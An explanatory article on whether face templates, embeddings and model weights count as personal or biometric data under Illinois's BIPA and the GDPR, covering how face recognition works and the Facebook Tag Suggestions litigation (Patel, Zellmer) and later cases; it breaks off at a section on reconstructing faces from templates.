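# Are Face Templates, Embeddings and Model Weights Personal Data? Biometric Litigation and the Regulation of Learned Representations

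## How a face becomes a list of numbers, and what the law calls the result

A face template is a list of numbers that face recognition software computes from one or more photographs of a person and stores to recognise that person in later ones. Phones, border gates, photo apps and police search tools use templates. Other programs turn voices, irises and written text into similar lists, and a large language model is itself a very long list of numbers set by training. Since the mid-2010s courts and regulators have had to decide which of these numbers the law protects as data about a person.

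In the United States, most of the lawsuits rest on Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008), which lets individuals sue a company that takes their biometric data without notice and written consent. In Europe, the governing law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and the UK kept in its own version after leaving. Neither law mentions neural networks, so somebody usually has to explain to the judge or regulator what the software does with a face.

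### From photograph to match

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides face recognition into two phases, enrolment and recognition. At enrolment the operator captures a picture of a known person, checks its quality, computes a template and stores the template. Some operators also keep the picture so that a human can settle doubtful matches. At recognition the software processes a new picture in the same way and compares the resulting template with the stored ones. Verification is a comparison with one person's stored template, as when a phone checks whether its owner is holding it. Identification is a search for an unknown face among many stored ones.

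Face recognition software processes images in a fixed series of steps. *City Sentinel*, a recent design for monitoring live camera feeds, is typical. A detector first finds the faces in each frame. The software then aligns each face, rotating and scaling it so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in standard positions. To do this, it has to locate landmarks on the face. Facebook's DeepFace system started from six points on the eyes, the tip of the nose and the mouth, according to *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, a 2018 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The parties in that case disputed whether such software scans "face geometry" at all.

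Next, a trained neural network converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs get similar lists. *City Sentinel* (2026) uses a list of 512 numbers that takes up about 2 kilobytes, so templates for a million people would fit in roughly 2 gigabytes. Finally, the software compares the new embedding with each stored one and reports a match if the similarity score exceeds a threshold, which *City Sentinel* sets at 0.35 based on experiments.

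### What training does to the numbers

The designers do not specify which features of a face the network should measure. They feed it a great many photographs, each tagged with the person it shows, and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *FaceNet* (2015), an influential early system, did this with triplets of photographs: an anchor *a*, a second picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. Writing *f* for the network's output, the training procedure tries to satisfy

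‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + m < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

for every triplet, where *m* is a fixed margin. In words, two pictures of one person should lie closer together than pictures of two people, with some room to spare. When a triplet breaks the rule, the procedure changes the weights slightly, which pulls the first pair together and pushes the second pair apart. Repeated over millions of triplets, this makes the list of numbers insensitive to lighting and pose and sensitive to who is in the picture. Many newer networks, among them the ArcFace model in *City Sentinel*, reach a similar result by a different route. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the procedure gives each person in the training set a reference vector on the surface of a sphere and works on the angles between vectors.

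When training ends, the designers freeze the weights. The network can then compute embeddings for people whose photographs were not in the training set, which makes it commercially useful. But the numbers have meaning only relative to the network that produced them. A second network trained from scratch will produce a different embedding of the same photograph, and the two embeddings cannot be usefully compared.

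This procedure does not assign each number to a particular facial feature, such as the width of the nose. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) ran 22,357 images of 3,531 people through a face-identification network, then tried to identify people from randomly chosen subsets of its output units. Accuracy held up well even with few units, because information about identity was spread across all of them. Some single numbers may still come close to representing a recognisable feature, such as a beard. *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding* (2021) found that for many facial attributes, one well-chosen neuron came, on average, within six percentage points of the benchmark result.

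Embeddings usually mix information about different features together. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) uses a second trained network to separate it, rewriting a face template as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Some of those entries track features such as a beard or a baseball hat, which the template contains even though they aren't part of anyone's identity and the recognition network wasn't explicitly trained to record them.

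### A worked example

Most systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the mechanics.

Suppose a camera picture gives the embedding x = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The operator has enrolled Ana, with the template (0.8, 0.6, 0), and Ben, with the template (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the division drops out. The score against Ana is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. Against Ben it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7 the software reports Ana and rejects Ben. (In the squared distances that *FaceNet* works with, the gaps are 0.08 and 1.04. If x really shows Ana, training with a margin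 of 0.2 would leave this triplet alone.)

Changing the threshold changes the result even if the vectors stay the same. At 0.98 the software reports no match, which is a missed match if the picture does show Ana. At 0.45 it reports both Ana and Ben. At *City Sentinel*'s 0.35 even Ana's and Ben's templates would match each other, because their similarity is 0.36. The last comparison is unfair to *City Sentinel*, since a threshold tuned for one network does not carry over to another, let alone to three invented numbers, but it shows how little a score means on its own.

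The set of stored faces matters as much, because changing it can change the result while the vector x stays the same. Without Ana's template, the software reports no match at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.45 it reports Ben, which is wrong if the picture shows Ana. If Ana's template is restored and a third person, Carl, is enrolled with the template (0.69, 0.72, 0), Carl scores about 0.99 and Ana falls to second place.

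Searches of this kind are hard because the person in the picture may not be among the stored faces. The software should then report no match, and the threshold is the usual way to make it do so. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) explains that lowering the threshold reduces the share of enrolled people the system misses but raises the share of strangers it matches to somebody. Every operator has to choose how to balance these two errors.

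A larger database makes the threshold harder to choose. Suppose that at some threshold the templates of two strangers match once in a million comparisons, and that the comparisons are independent. A search among 1,000 strangers then produces a false match about once in 1,000 searches, while a search among a million produces at least one about 63% of the time. Good networks make errors very rare. Kim and colleagues cite a US government test of border photographs in which the best systems missed only 0.13% of enrolled people in a gallery of 12.4 million. They also mention a database reported to hold 50 billion faces, a scale at which even tiny error rates produce many false matches.

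### Embeddings, templates, hashes, weights and activations

Court papers and privacy policies often use these terms interchangeably, but the things they describe differ mainly in what the software computes them from and how long they last.

| | Computed from | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One input, such as a cropped photograph of a face | As long as somebody keeps it, which may be milliseconds |
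| Face template | One embedding, or several of the same person | Until the operator deletes it |
| Perceptual hash | A whole image, background included | As long as the list that contains it |
| Weights | The entire training set, often millions of images | The life of the model, unchanged from one input to the next |
| Activations | One input, at every layer of the network | Normally until the network has finished with that input |

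A face template is an embedding that an operator has stored to represent one person, and it may be built from several pictures. If x does show Ana, averaging it with her existing template gives (0.7, 0.7, 0), which scores 0.99 against both originals and will probably match her next photograph better. Companies and courts also use other names for a template, including "face signature", "faceprint" and "face vector".

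A perceptual hash is cruder, and is good at finding copies of an image but cannot reliably find other pictures of the same person. One simple version shrinks a picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one, giving a 64-digit code. A resized copy of the picture gets the same or nearly the same code. A second photograph of the same person in a different room can get a code as different from the first as a stranger's would be.

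A model's weights are the same whoever stands in front of the camera, while its activations, the temporary numbers it computes between input and output, are new each time. *Glyph* (2026), a system for interpreting medical AI models, for example, freezes the weights after training and then computes new features for each sample. Activations and embeddings are less distinct than the table suggests. An embedding is the activations of one layer, usually the last, that an engineer has chosen to read out, and a line of code determines whether those numbers are discarded after a millisecond or stored for ten years.

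### What BIPA covers

BIPA and the GDPR use similar words for different things. Here are the five categories that matter most, side by side.

| Term | What it covers | Role of identification | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric identifier (BIPA, section 10) | Retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of hand or face geometry | Absent from the definition | Duties of notice, consent and deletion |
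| Biometric information (BIPA, section 10) | Information based on a biometric identifier, in any form | Somebody must use it to identify an individual | The same duties |
| Personal data (GDPR, Article 4(1)) | Any information relating to a living person | The person must be identified or identifiable | The GDPR applies |
| Biometric data (GDPR, Article 4(14)) | Personal data that results from specific technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics | The data must allow or confirm unique identification | A label, with no extra duty of its own |
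| Special category biometric data (GDPR, Article 9(1)) | Biometric data as above | Unique identification must be the purpose of the processing | A ban, with exceptions |

Illinois's BIPA defines "biometric identifier" with a closed list, followed by a long list of exclusions that includes photographs, written signatures, demographic data and descriptions such as height or eye colour. Its definition of "biometric information" is much broader, covering data "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared", but it leaves out anything derived from an excluded item.

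This makes the legal status of face templates unclear, because nearly all of them come from photographs. If a template is merely information derived from a photograph, the Act does not cover it. If computing it amounts to a "scan of face geometry", the template is a biometric identifier even though it came from a photograph. The Act does not define "scan" or "geometry". Much of the litigation depends on which reading is correct, and on the fact that, as the table shows, the words "used to identify an individual" appear in the definition of biometric information but not in the definition of biometric identifier.

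Under section 15(a), a company "in possession" of either kind of data must publish a written policy on how long it keeps the data. It must destroy the data once the original purpose is met or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Before a company may "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" the data, section 15(b) requires it to tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, why and for how long, and to get a written release, for which an electronic signature is enough. A company can concede that it possesses the data while disputing that it obtained them, or the reverse. Further subsections ban the sale of biometric data, restrict disclosure and set a standard for security.

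The legislature's stated reason was that people can change a stolen social security number but not their biometrics. This reasoning also applies to templates. A company can cancel a stolen template by switching to a new network, but the person's face stays the same, and anybody with a photograph of it can compute another template.

BIPA became commercially important because section 20 lets "any person aggrieved" sue. Successful plaintiffs can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater, plus lawyers' fees. For a time, defendants risked damages for every scan. A worker who clocks in and out by fingerprint makes about 500 scans a year, which comes to $500,000 at $1,000 per scan. In August 2024 the legislature amended the Act so that repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same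 method counts as a single violation, which reduces that worker's claim to $1,000. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and its neighbours, applied the change to cases already pending when it passed. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment changed the remedy but not the standards of liability. A class of a million users could still claim $1 billion at the lowest rate. Government agencies are exempt, as are contractors while they work for state or local government, so BIPA does not cover a police department's own use of face recognition.

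Judges have decided many BIPA disputes before trial. On a motion to dismiss, the judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. On a motion for summary judgment, usually after both sides have gathered evidence, the judge rules for one side if no genuine dispute about a material fact remains and the law entitles that side to win.

### What the GDPR covers

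The GDPR starts from a far broader concept than BIPA. Its *CHAPTER I General provisions* define personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and Article 4(1) adds that identification may be direct or indirect. A photograph of a recognisable person is therefore personal data, whereas BIPA expressly excludes photographs. The difficult term is "identifiable", which is explained in Recital 26, part of the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, although recitals are not binding in themselves, according to the commentary in *GDPR Recitals*. Under Recital 26, deciding whether a person is identifiable involves considering all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, "such as singling out".

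The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, explained how it reads this test in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It adopted the guidelines in July for public consultation, so the wording may still change. On this reading, identifying somebody means distinguishing them from others in a given context in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in reality, though it need not be zero. The factors include the cost and time involved, the technology available now and in the foreseeable future, and any additional information the holder could get, including through third parties. A legal prohibition can rule out a method if people actually obey it, but a promise in a contract does not count as a legal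 prohibition. The EDPB also warns against arguing that the holder has no motive to identify anyone.

Because the test looks at what a particular holder can do, the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. A shop that keeps nameless templates of people it suspects of theft can pick them out at the door and have a guard follow them, so the templates are personal data for the shop. If someone steals the file and the shop used a publicly available network, they can easily run photographs from social media through the same network and look for high similarity scores. They can also attempt inversion, which reconstructs a likeness of the face from the template. A holder who had no access to the network, could not find out which one it was, and was unlikely to pass the file to anyone better equipped would be much less able to identify people, and would have at least a respectable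 argument that the templates are anonymous in their possession.

The definition may stay unchanged for now. The European Commission proposed revising it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, but White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to keep the existing wording. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

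Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that can "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. Under Recital 51, which PANELFIT's *Biometric data* quotes in its guidance for researchers, a photograph counts as biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that permit unique identification or authentication. Computing a face template is the obvious example, and the GDPR avoids BIPA's difficulty over templates made from photographs.

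The strictest rule is in *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*. It prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", unless an exception such as explicit consent or substantial public interest applies. Article 4(14) defines biometric data partly by what they make possible, but the ban depends on the operator's purpose. The *Biometrics insight report* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, likewise treats biometric data as special category data once an organisation uses them to identify someone. So if the shop matches a customer's 512 numbers against its list of suspected thieves, it needs one of the Article 9 exceptions. If it uses the same numbers only to guess the customer's age for its sales statistics, they may still be biometric data under Article 4(14), but on this reading Article 9(1)'s ban on processing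 biometric data does not apply.

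## Facebook's Tag Suggestions: the same technology judged twice

BIPA leaves open whether computing a template from a photograph is a "scan of face geometry", and whether a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone. Both questions reached the federal courts after Illinois residents sued Facebook (now Meta) over Tag Suggestions, a feature it launched in 2010. People with Facebook accounts settled for $650 million. A man without an account, who sued on behalf of other non-users, lost, although the same software had processed his face in the same way up to the last step.

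### How the feature worked

Facebook users can tag a friend in a photograph, which attaches the friend's name and a link to their profile. Tag Suggestions suggested whom to tag. Judge Ryan Nelson (2024) divides the process into four stages in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the appeal decision against the man without an account. The software first detected any faces in an uploaded photograph and cropped them out. It then tried to align each crop, and stopped processing any face it could not align. From each aligned crop it computed an embedding, which Facebook called a "face signature". Finally, it compared the signature with stored face templates and, if one was similar enough, suggested the name of the person whose template it was.

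The software compared a signature only with the templates of people who were connected to the uploader and had face recognition switched on, rather than searching all of Facebook's billion or more users. Comparing against fewer templates keeps false matches down.

According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that filed a brief in the users' case, Facebook calculated each template from photographs in which the user was tagged. Judge Sandra Ikuta (2019) records in *Patel v. Facebook, Inc* that Facebook did this for users who had been tagged at least once, had not opted out and met some further criteria. Facebook told the appeal court in its *Appellant's Brief* (2018) that it deleted the template of anyone who opted out, deleted every signature straight after the comparison whether or not it matched, and never built templates for people without accounts.

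Facebook's researchers had already published the design in *DeepFace* (Taigman et al., 2014). Their system used the same four stages, with a three-dimensional model of the face to align it and a nine-layer network with more than 120 million weights to compute the signature. They trained the network on four million pictures of more than 4,000 people. It scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. In 2018 Facebook agreed that the paper described its technology, which made the paper one of the plaintiffs' most useful exhibits.

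### What counts as a scan of face geometry

The users' case, In re Facebook, depended largely on whether the company was collecting and storing scans of face geometry. Both sides asked for summary judgment, and on 14 May 2018 Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused both requests. The parties did not seriously dispute the text of the source code, but they disagreed about how to describe what it did.

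Atif Hashmi, the plaintiffs' expert, examined the code and found two places where the software used the layout of the face. During alignment, it located the eyes, nose, mouth and chin to turn the face to the front, a step that starts from six landmark points in the DeepFace design. Then, in computing the signature, the network extracted increasingly complex features until it had a set of numbers that, in Hashmi's view, represented the landmarks. The DeepFace paper supported his view, stating that the network captures relations between distant parts of a face, such as the position and shape of the eyes and of the mouth. The plaintiffs also had internal emails suggesting that Facebook knew it was collecting what the industry would normally call biometric data.

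Matthew Turk, for Facebook, answered that the network analyses all the pixels and does not look for any feature a human would pick out. He said it had learned by trial and error which patterns of pixel values distinguish one person from another, without being programmed to measure eyes. He added that the software would calculate a face signature even from a picture of something other than a face.

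Both descriptions fit what researchers know about such networks. Turk was right that training doesn't assign any single number to the nose, but a network that learns its own criteria can still learn geometric ones. If moving someone's eyes slightly further apart would change the signature, then the signature carries information about the arrangement of the face. The designers also built the alignment step to find facial landmarks. The network can produce signatures for other pictures too, but that doesn't mean its signatures of faces contain no geometric information.

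Facebook tried to make the experts' dispute irrelevant by arguing that "scan" implies an explicit measurement, such as the distance between a person's eyes. Donato relied on dictionary definitions, under which "scan" means to examine something, often systematically and to obtain data. "Geometry," in everyday use, means a configuration, or the relative arrangement of parts. Neither definition requires distances or angles, and Donato thought that a legislature trying to regulate an emerging technology had not meant to cover only one way of building it.

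Under this reading, neither Facebook nor the plaintiffs could win without a trial. The parties still disputed what the software did with the arrangement of a face, and a reasonable jury could have sided with either expert, so the question had to go to trial, which Donato had set for 9 July. But the two experts were reading the same code, and their accounts of it were largely compatible. The jury would have had to decide whether a learned function of an aligned face amounts to a scan of that face's geometry, which looks at least as much like a question about the statute as a question of fact.

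### Data taken from photographs

Facebook also argued that BIPA covers only live, in-person scans. Tag Suggestions used only photographs, and the Act excludes photographs and information derived from them. If accepted, this argument would have ended the case whatever the experts thought.

Donato had rejected this at an earlier stage of the case and rejected it again in 2018. Federal judges in northern Illinois had also rejected it in suits against two companies that handle customers' photographs: Norberg v. Shutterfly (2015), Rivera v. Google (2017) and Monroy v. Shutterfly (2017). Norberg was decided seven years after the statute passed. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025), a student article in the University of Chicago's law review, quotes the judge in that case as "unaware of any judicial interpretation of the statute".

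The text supports these rulings. The exclusion for derived information appears only in the definition of biometric information. A scan of face geometry is on the separate list of identifiers, and nothing on that list requires the scan to be of a person rather than a photograph. Read this way, the Act lets a company store somebody's photograph but may require consent before the company runs face recognition on it. Facebook's reading would exempt everything derived from an image. That would leave very little for the face geometry entry to cover, because even a door camera that scans a visitor "live" captures an image first and computes the template from it.

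Facebook then argued that it should owe no damages, even for negligence, because it had reasonably understood the Act to exempt photographs. Donato doubted that a mistake about the law could excuse a negligent violation, and left open only whether such a mistake might rule out the higher rate of $5,000.

### Patel v. Facebook and the settlement

The trial did not take place in July because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had halted the case while Facebook appealed Donato's decision to let the users sue as a class. The class consisted of Facebook users in Illinois for whom the company had created and stored a template after 7 June 2011.

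Facebook mainly argued that nobody had been harmed. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury, and the three named plaintiffs had testified that they suffered no real harm. Facebook had only suggested their names to friends, who already knew what they looked like.

Ikuta, writing for the panel in August 2019, answered by listing what a stored template makes possible. Facebook could use it to find the person in any of the hundreds of millions of photographs that users uploaded each day, and to work out where the person had been and with whom. The panel thought it likely that a template could also be used to identify the person from a surveillance photo taken in the street, and suggested that it could unlock the person's phone. The phone example is doubtful, because a phone's own network could not use Facebook's template unless someone first reconstructed a face from it, but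 the rest of the list is sound. The panel held that creating a template without consent, as the plaintiffs alleged Facebook had done, invades a person's privacy and is an injury in itself.

Ikuta described the software as extracting geometric data points, "such as the distance between the eyes, nose, and ears". Five years later Nelson, on the same court, wrote that face signatures reveal neither facial features nor the distances between them. Neither description had been established at trial. Ikuta's wording comes almost word for word from the complaint, and judges generally presume that a complaint's allegations are true at the stage Patel had reached. Nelson's description follows a Facebook employee's sworn statement. So neither opinion is good authority on how face recognition works.

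The users then settled for $650 million, and Facebook gave up the tagging feature, partly because of the settlement (Donato, 2022, *Zellmer v. Facebook, Inc.*). No jury ever decided whether the software scans face geometry.

### People without accounts

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photographs of him and Facebook's software computed face signatures from them. In 2018 he sued on behalf of himself and other Illinois residents without accounts, a group Judge Donato described as just about everyone in Illinois whom the settlement did not cover. Donato had also handled Gullen v. Facebook, an earlier suit over the faces of certain non-users, which he dismissed in 2018 for reasons unrelated to Zellmer's claims.

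In March 2022 Donato ruled for Facebook on the main claim, under section 15(b), without deciding whether the signatures were biometric identifiers. Donato held that it would be "patently unreasonable" to make Facebook notify people who were total strangers to it and obtain their consent. The legislature's findings mention grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, all places where a business knows it is dealing with somebody. Under Zellmer's reading, Facebook would have had to regularly identify every non-user in Illinois and find a way to write to them.

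Donato had pressed Zellmer's lawyers on what Facebook could realistically do. They suggested that users might consent as the "legally authorized representatives" of the people in their pictures, or that Facebook could apply face recognition only to photographs whose uploader had written permission from everyone shown. Neither would work for a photograph taken in a restaurant with strangers at the next table.

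Zellmer claimed under section 15(a) that Facebook had published no retention policy, and Donato let the claim continue because the parties disagreed about facts that he thought it would take a trial to settle. Facebook said that it deleted signatures that matched no template, and Zellmer said that this was not always so. A Facebook engineer stated that signatures were useless for identifying unknown faces because they work only with the company's existing templates, which Zellmer also disputed. Eight months later, Donato dismissed the claim on another ground, that Zellmer had suffered no injury of his own.

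### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit rejected Donato's reasoning on section 15(b) but kept the result. Nelson, writing for the three judges, relied on the text of the section, which forbids a company to obtain "a person's or a customer's" biometric data without consent. Because the legislature named persons as well as customers, BIPA protects people who have no dealings with the company. It does so even though compliance would be impractical, because Illinois courts apply clear statutory language even when the consequences are harsh or absurd.

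Meta won on the meaning of the word "identifier". Zellmer argued that the Act defines a biometric identifier by a list, that a scan of face geometry is on the list, and that the words "used to identify an individual" appear only in the definition of biometric information. A legislature that includes a condition in one definition and omits it from another presumably does so deliberately. Nelson replied that being on the list is necessary but not sufficient, because the item must also be an identifier in the ordinary sense, meaning something that identifies.

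Nelson relied on Bond v. United States (2014) for this reading. A woman had spread irritant chemicals on a car door, a mailbox and a door knob to give her husband's lover a rash, and prosecutors charged her under a chemical weapons law whose definition covered any toxic chemical. The Supreme Court let the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" limit that definition. Nelson likewise let the ordinary meaning of "biometric identifier" limit BIPA's definition, and found support elsewhere in the Act. Everything on its list of biometric identifiers is unique to a person. Section 15(e) requires companies to guard biometric data as they guard other confidential and sensitive information, which the Act defines as information that can be used to uniquely identify somebody. Several federal district courts, including the court in Rivera, had also read the term this way.

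The argument from section 15(e) is good, but the appeal to precedent is weaker than Nelson made it sound. Nelson wrote of a "broad consensus", but Ferrero cites two 2024 decisions by federal judges in northern Illinois, Konow v. Brink's and Brown v. AS Beauty, that found no such requirement in the Act. Brown came out less than four weeks before Nelson's opinion.

Nelson gave one more reason, that otherwise Meta would have to "abandon key services" or risk perpetual liability. The law professor Eric Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, notes the irony: this is the policy concern that the panel had just faulted Donato for. The concern was also thinner than it looked. In 2018 Donato had seen evidence that Facebook could turn features on and off for particular states "with apparent ease", and by 2024 Tag Suggestions no longer existed anywhere. (Turning it off for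 Illinois users would not have covered an Illinois resident in a picture uploaded from Ohio, but then it is not obvious that BIPA reaches that picture.)

On the facts, Meta relied on a declaration by Gary McCoy, one of its product managers. He said that a face signature is a string of numbers that reveals nothing about the geometry of the face, that it cannot be reverse-engineered, and that Facebook does not save it. On his account, non-users were therefore anonymous to Facebook.

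Zellmer answered with evidence that the signature could predict a person's age and sex, that the software switched on a "recognizable indicator" for his face, and that it recorded the face's coordinates in the picture. The panel found none of this enough. The indicator meant only that the picture contained a face fit for the next stage, and the coordinates gave the face's position and size. Knowing a person's sex rules out about half the population, and adding their age still does not identify them. Besides, the software had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman.

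Unlike Donato, the panel saw no factual dispute. It held that "on the record before us" face signatures cannot identify people, and so are neither biometric identifiers nor biometric information. In a footnote, it left undecided whether creating a signature and deleting it almost at once counts as collecting it.

### Whether a signature can identify somebody

The arithmetic supports the panel's view that age and sex are not enough to identify a person. Illinois has about 12.8 million residents, so knowing a person's sex leaves some 6.4 million candidates, and also knowing their age to the year still leaves around 80,000. But the panel did not address another reason the evidence mattered. Nelson's opinion states that no one can work back from a signature "to derive information about a person", yet software that predicts age and sex from the signature does this. McCoy's claim can mean at most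 that nobody could rebuild the face, and researchers have since come close to doing that with templates from other networks.

Face recognition systems identify a face by comparing its template with templates already linked to names, not by reverse-engineering the template. Police identify a fingerprint on a glass the same way, since the print itself contains no name either.

Ana and Ben have Facebook accounts and, as before, the templates (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their friend Dora has no account. Somebody uploads a picture of Dora, and the software computes the signature (0.6, 0, 0.8). It scores 0.48 against Ana and 0.64 against Ben, so at a threshold of 0.7 the software suggests nobody and deletes the signature. The next day it computes (0.8, 0, 0.6) from another picture of Dora, which scores 0.64 against Ana and 0.48 against Ben. The software again suggests nobody and deletes the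 signature, so Dora is anonymous to Facebook on both days.

But Dora's two signatures score 0.96 against each other. If Facebook had saved the first with her name, the software would have named her on the second day, even though both signatures would have been the same as they are now. A signature, including Ana's or Ben's, identifies a person only when it is compared with a set of templates that includes that person's.

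Facebook's lawyers put this more clearly than McCoy did. In papers quoted in MediaPost's *Court Sides With Meta In Biometric Privacy Battle Over 'Face Signatures'*, they wrote that Facebook stores no templates for non-users and "as a result" could not use their signatures to identify anyone. The engineer Donato cited in 2022 had made the same point. Both statements describe what Facebook kept on its servers, and the same reasoning would apply to any kind of biometric data. A company with one fingerprint and no file of prints cannot identify anybody either, yet Nelson, in explaining the list, treats a fingerprint as an identifier because it can identify a person "in the proper context".

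Nelson distinguished Patel because the plaintiffs there had alleged that Facebook made face templates, whereas it had made only a face signature for Zellmer. But Ikuta had described the templates as face signatures that Facebook had already matched to a profile. If signatures could not identify people, neither could templates, and Tag Suggestions could not have worked. The difference between Zellmer and the users covered by the settlement was that Facebook had stored numbers for those users next to their names.

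The result is defensible on that basis. BIPA does not regulate photographs, and anyone with a photograph and a suitable network can compute a signature. A rule based on what a company could do if it built a different system would therefore cover everyone who keeps photographs. A more sensible test is what the company could do with the data it had. By its own account, Facebook had Zellmer's signature for a fraction of a second and could compare it only with other people's templates.

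That defence, though, depends on whether Facebook really deleted the signatures, one of the facts Donato thought a trial had to settle. That fact belongs to the footnote's question of whether Facebook "collected" anything. Facebook may also have had non-users' names. According to the complaint in the users' case, people tagged non-users in photographs as well as users, and Goldman points out that a caption could also supply a non-user's name. Goldman reads the panel as requiring that a signature identify a person without other data, and doubts that much biometric data could pass such a test. Computer scientists routinely re-identify people by combining scraps of data, so they would not accept that test.

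The outcome depended partly on the record. Zellmer had to put forward specific facts, and none of those he relied on came from a matching test. The obvious test was to run two photographs of him through the network and compare their signatures. Taigman and colleagues had published very good results from a test of that kind, though Facebook may have changed its network by the time it processed Zellmer's pictures. Nelson's opinion does not mention their paper. The words "on the record before us" leave another plaintiff free to bring better evidence.

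### What later courts have made of it

The Illinois Supreme Court has final authority over what BIPA means, and it had not addressed this question when Ferrero's article appeared in 2025. Until it does, the Ninth Circuit's reading binds the federal trial courts in its own territory. That territory includes California, where Meta and several other large technology companies are based and often sued, so the reading matters more than it might for most state laws. Courts in Illinois don't have to follow Zellmer. The Seventh Circuit, whose views on Illinois law other federal courts usually defer to, left the question open in August 2026. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (2026), the court, in an opinion by Judge Lee, assumed "without deciding" that the face templates fell under BIPA and resolved the case on other grounds.

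Ferrero found that district courts citing Zellmer in the months after the ruling went further than the Ninth Circuit. They asked whether the defendant itself could identify a person, where Nelson had asked whether a face signature could. Ten days after Zellmer, in Tibbs v. Arlo Technologies, a California court considered the claims of delivery drivers whose faces a home security camera had allegedly scanned at the door. Arlo, the manufacturer, objected that it had no names, phone numbers or email addresses for them. The drivers suggested that Arlo could match their faces to public social media profiles, which the company called an implausible hypothetical. The court appears to have accepted that Arlo itself had to be capable of identifying the drivers, but found that they had alleged enough.

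Under this approach, the legal status of the same face scan can depend on whether the person also entered a name or contact details. In Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy, a 2022 case about passport photos that later courts have relied on, the judge first ruled against the customers because they had not alleged that CVS could connect their scans with their identities. They amended the complaint to say that they had entered their names, email addresses and phone numbers at a terminal in the shop before the scan, and the claim went ahead. In the Samsung case, the plaintiffs lost the first round before the trial judge in 2024 because they had made no similar allegation.

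Ferrero thinks this is too narrow and proposes that a scan should count if anybody could use it to identify the person. Otherwise, a company could collect the faces of millions of people whose names it doesn't have and pass them to a data broker that has the names, without being liable under BIPA. Ferrero also addresses the objections that companies would find this rule hard to apply and that it would expose them to a great deal of liability.

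The proposal is also less consistent with Zellmer than Ferrero suggests. Ferrero accepts the panel's finding that no one could use Facebook's signatures to identify people, and so puts them outside the Act. But Ferrero says the Act would cover Samsung's templates, because somebody could compare them with pictures of known people. Somebody could do the same with any signature that is kept long enough. On Ferrero's test, the signatures in Zellmer would fall outside the Act only because Facebook deleted them.

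Defendants have not won every case. In Hartman v. Meta, two families sued over Facebook Messenger, which can add filters to users' faces during video calls. Meta argued that it had nothing to link the scans to individual users, and that the software only estimates where the parts of a face are. In September 2024 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, in southern Illinois, agreed that Meta itself had to be able to make the link. But she let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs had created usernames and, for the children's version, supplied their children's names, which made it plausible at that stage that the estimates could identify somebody.

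In February 2026 Rosenstengel ruled that Illinois law governs the case even though Facebook's terms specify California law, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Messenger Biometric Privacy Suit Will Stay in Illinois* (2026). In May the judge allowed Meta to take that ruling to the appeals court, according to Beecher Local's *Meta to ask appeals court to end biometrics suit over Messenger filters* (2026). If Meta loses there, it can still argue that the software cannot identify anyone, a claim Rosenstengel said "may well be validated in discovery".

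## What can be recovered from a face template

Meta won *Zellmer* partly on its product manager's statement that a face signature is a string of numbers that nobody can reverse-engineer. Researchers had begun testing such claims before Zellmer sued. They rebuild faces from templates, predict traits from them, and match one system's templates against another's. Nearly all of them use openly available networks such as ArcFace, so their results do not establish what Facebook's signatures contained, but they do show what information usually remains in the output of a network trained to tell people apart.

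### Training a second network to work backwards

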